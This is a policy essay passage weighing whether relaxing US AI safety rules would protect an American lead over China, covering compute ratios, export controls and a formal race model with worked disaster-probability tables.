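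For the two countries as a whole, Wang puts the American advantage in computing at about seven to one and Parrack (2026) at nine to one. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack argues that this advantage matters more than a few months of research. As AI does more of the research, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. If American laboratories moved a fifth of their computing from new capabilities to safety, a nine-to-one advantage would still be about seven to one.

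Parrack also considers the possibility that China pools its computing power in a single project while American companies keep theirs separate. If four American laboratories split the nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have only a little more than twice as much computing power as the Chinese project.

### Would the lead last?

Abiri thinks AI leads disappear too quickly to be worth much. In one public ranking, where users choose between two chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much computing power at the time and attracted almost twelve times as much private investment. He attributes the narrower gap to cheaper training, open models, and researchers who change jobs or countries.

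Asia Society adds that AI has no finish line and that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. The nuclear case also shows how hard it is to turn a lead into lasting power. Between 1945 and 1949, the United States could have stopped the Soviet programme only by threatening or starting a war, and it did neither.

The best reply is that AI might not behave like earlier technologies once it can do AI research. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its AI then makes research four times as fast. In the six months before its rival reaches the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old speed. If its AI keeps getting better at research, the gap grows further. Alvin Graylin, a researcher at Stanford, rejects this reasoning in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, but Amodei says that the process began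 in the summer of 2026. The record of 2024 can't settle who is right, because people did most of the research then.

If self-improvement does make leads last, a government has reason to value every month of its lead. But it has even more reason to want careful testing, because self-improvement would also leave people less time to notice that an AI system had gone wrong. If Abiri is right that everything spreads within months, weakening an American rule gains little, but keeping it also protects Americans less, because dangerous abilities will soon be available from developers elsewhere.

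### Does a slower America mean a slower China?

Some of China's AI progress comes from American progress. Elgan lists the ways American advances reach China: open models, distillation, hidden access through intermediaries, hiring, academic work and theft. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) compares China to a water skier behind an American speedboat, who slows down when the boat does. The article cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who says Chinese developers depend on distillation because China has only about a tenth of America's computing power.

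How much a safety rule would shrink the American lead over China depends on how much of China's progress comes from the United States. Suppose the lead is eight months and a new rule delays American research by three. If all of China's progress came from the United States, China would be delayed equally and the lead would still be eight months. If none of it did, the lead would fall to five months, and if half did, to about six and a half.

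Nobody knows how much of China's AI progress depends on American work, but it can't be all of it. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reached the top of a worldwide ranking for coding by AI agents, which it couldn't have done only by following American models. American policy is also reducing this dependence. In November, according to Parekh (2026) in his newsletter *AI*, Washington and the American laboratories moved against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation at the same time. The more these efforts succeed, the more of China's remaining progress will be its own, and the less an American slowdown will slow it.

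Rules also differ in whom they slow. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a forum post, points out that incident reporting and clearer liability need not slow American laboratories, while limits on publishing research or sharing model weights would slow foreign developers more than American ones. Such limits would lengthen the American lead, but they would also hurt people who benefit from open models, including many American companies and academics.

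### Chip controls as an alternative

A government can lengthen its lead by speeding up its own laboratories or by slowing its rival's. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls cost Nvidia about $8 billion in sales in one quarter of 2025, according to figures Abiri cites, but they don't require any American laboratory to skip a safety test.

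Export controls seem to limit Chinese computing power. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei's chips to improve substantially, but think the controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. China has more computing power than Huawei's output suggests, because Chinese companies have also used smuggled and rented Nvidia chips.

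It is less clear that the controls preserve the lead in AI models. Asia Society notes that the gap shrank while the controls tightened. American Global Strategies thinks controls on general-purpose AI technology may already have outlived their usefulness, because they encourage China to develop substitutes. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. Pensalwar (2026), who supports the controls, expects Congress to add new ones but says in *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* that it should not stop there.

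Most of this evidence comes from years when the controls leaked. If the November measures hold, the next year or two will be a better test, and Ahmed's forecast of a nine-month gap suggests they may work. Until then, chip controls look like a safer way to protect a lead than weaker safety rules, but an uncertain one.

Export controls also invite retaliation. In October 2025, shortly after the United States extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that American carmakers and weapons makers need. The two governments then suspended both measures for a year. Relaxing AI safety rules would be less likely to provoke this kind of response, though China could still respond by speeding up its own AI development.

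### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2013. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone equally.

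A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe win at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

The result depends on what the teams know. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses:

s = μ/(ne), or 1 if that is smaller

If every capability is public, the leader's choice depends on Δ, its lead over the team in second place:

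s = Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller

If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team must choose a level below s − Δ to overtake it, which gives the second team a payoff of up to s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking is better once s is above Δ/e, so the leader can't go higher than that without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

With μ at 1, these formulas give the following average chances of disaster:

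| | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Every capability is public | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that a disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, more enmity between them, or more information about each other's capabilities. The result about information surprised them. A team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, whereas a team that doesn't know its rivals' positions has less reason to. Two governments might still be better off if they could check each other's safety rules, as in the stag hunt.

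The formula for public capabilities supports Amodei's view that a lead allows more safety, and it partly supports the competition argument. Suppose an American laboratory leads a Chinese one by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The American laboratory chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. If an American law then required perfect safety, the Chinese laboratory could win with a safety level just under 0.7. The chance of disaster would fall to 30%, but the payoff, as the United States values it, would fall from 0.6 to 0.35. A rule that sets a laboratory back by more than its lead can therefore hurt the country that adopts it.

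But the United States has several leading laboratories, and the nearest competitor of each is probably American. Suppose a second American laboratory is only 0.05 behind the first, while the Chinese one is still 0.3 behind. The leader then chooses a safety level of just 0.1, because the other American laboratory would otherwise overtake it, and the chance of disaster is 90%. A law that required just under 0.6 from both American laboratories would cut that chance to about 40%, and an American laboratory would still beat the Chinese one. Both American laboratories would have preferred to be more careful, but doing so alone would have given the other an advantage. This is essentially Amodei's case for coordination among companies in democratic countries.

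The model simplifies by assuming that teams can't copy one another, that they race only once, and that customers don't pay extra for safety. Later models change some of these assumptions. The Anh Han and colleagues (2020) let developers choose repeatedly between a safe, slow path and a faster, unsafe one. When developers can reach dominance quickly, those that ignore safety tend to win, and rules help only under some combinations of risk and speed. When dominance takes a long time, society does better under some conditions if developers take more risks. A government would therefore need to know how long the race will last to tell which rules help.

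Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race to superintelligence is self-defeating. If the first superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival who expected this would have strong reason to attack first. The belief that motivates the race therefore also makes it extremely dangerous. They think the two countries would do better to cooperate, provided each can verify the other's cooperation. In Jensen and colleagues' model of industrial policy, only a very large lead reliably allows a developer to take safety precautions, so a lead of a few months gives a country little assurance that it can do so.

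### "Better us than them"

A supporter of lighter rules may admit that such rules make American AI less safe but argue that Chinese AI would be worse. The constructed Cournot example can test this argument. When the government drops the rule that costs the home firm 6 per unit, the home firm sells 24 units and the foreign firm's sales fall from 20 to 18. Suppose the rule prevented harm of 10 per unit, all of it at home.

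Dropping the rule therefore adds 24 harmful home units and removes 2 foreign ones. This causes 240 of harm and raises the home firm's profit by 176, so the country loses 64. To make up for that loss, each of the 2 foreign units would have to do more than 32 of harm to the home country, over three times as much as an unregulated home unit. For someone who thinks profits are irrelevant, the 176 doesn't count and that threshold rises to 120.

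Paying the home firm's compliance costs would displace just as much of the foreign product as dropping the safety rule would, no matter how dangerous that product is, and it would keep the home firm's own products safe.

This calculation suits ordinary products better than a race with one winner, where what matters is which side's AI comes first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the home country has a 70% chance of winning with a safety rule in place. The winning AI would cause a disaster 5% of the time if the home country won and 20% of the time if the rival did. Dropping the rule doubles the home country's risk to 10% but raises its chance of winning by either ten percentage points or one.

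| | Keep the rule | Drop it and gain ten points | Drop it and gain one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home country wins | 70% | 80% | 71% |
| Disaster, whoever wins | 9.5% | 12% | 12.9% |
| Rival wins without a disaster | 24% | 16% | 23.2% |

The Chinese rival's AI is more dangerous in every column, but dropping the rule makes a disaster more likely in both cases. The reason to drop it anyway is to prevent a safe Chinese victory. With a gain of ten points, dropping the rule is worthwhile if such a victory would be at least 31% as bad as a disaster, which many people who fear Chinese domination would accept. With a gain of one point, it would have to be more than four times as bad as a disaster, which is hard to believe if the disaster could kill a large part of humanity.

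The security version of the argument can justify relaxing a rule that greatly affects who wins if the rule prevents only a modest amount of risk. A long halt to training might be such a rule, but testing, reporting and audit rules that shorten a lead of several months by a few weeks probably aren't.

Abiri has another reply to the idea that democracies should develop advanced AI first. He argues that a country that does so without good safeguards will quickly lose control of what it built, because others can steal the model or remove its safety training. In 2023, for example, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked online within days of their limited release. LLaMA was a research model that Meta had sent to many outsiders, so the leak is weak evidence of how well a laboratory could guard a system it considered vital. But it adds to the case for keeping strict rules on guarding weights.

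### Which earlier objections return

Foreign retaliation is a bigger problem for the security version than for the profit version, because a government that can accept losing some aircraft sales may not accept the prospect of permanent subordination. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that keeps it in second place forever, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual one. Chinese experts quoted by Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, see both Amodei's proposal and the opposition to it as attempts to contain China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) went further, predicting that rivals would sabotage the AI projects of a state that tried to dominate through AI. If that prediction is right, racing ahead could shorten the lead or start a war.

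The government also still lacks information. Serious estimates of the lead in 2026 ranged from two months to nine, so a rule that delayed developers by three months could use up the whole lead or only a third of it. A government knows more about some points here than it does about profits, since it can test models itself and has spies. But much of that evidence is secret, so outsiders can't check what officials conclude from it. Testing also can't settle how bad a safe Chinese victory would be, because that is partly a moral judgement.

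Secrecy also makes capture harder to spot. A legislator can ask what jobs a subsidy created, but may not be allowed to see whether a weaker rule improved the country's defences. Companies that sell AI to the armed forces have more reason to stress the threat. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons. In 2025 it dropped that promise and urged the government to adopt a "pro-innovation approach that protects national security".

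The objections about small rents, price competition and foreign ownership don't apply when the goal is security. But neither does the best argument that strategic trade theory offers for weakening a rule, which is that paying for compliance costs more in taxes than it appears to. A government that believes the country's survival is at stake would hardly object to paying $1.56 for a dollar's worth of help. It could pay for audits and secure test sites, and hire enough evaluators to finish in days what now takes weeks. But some failures appear only after a system has run for a long time, and money can't shorten the tests for those, so the government would have to choose between safety and its lead.
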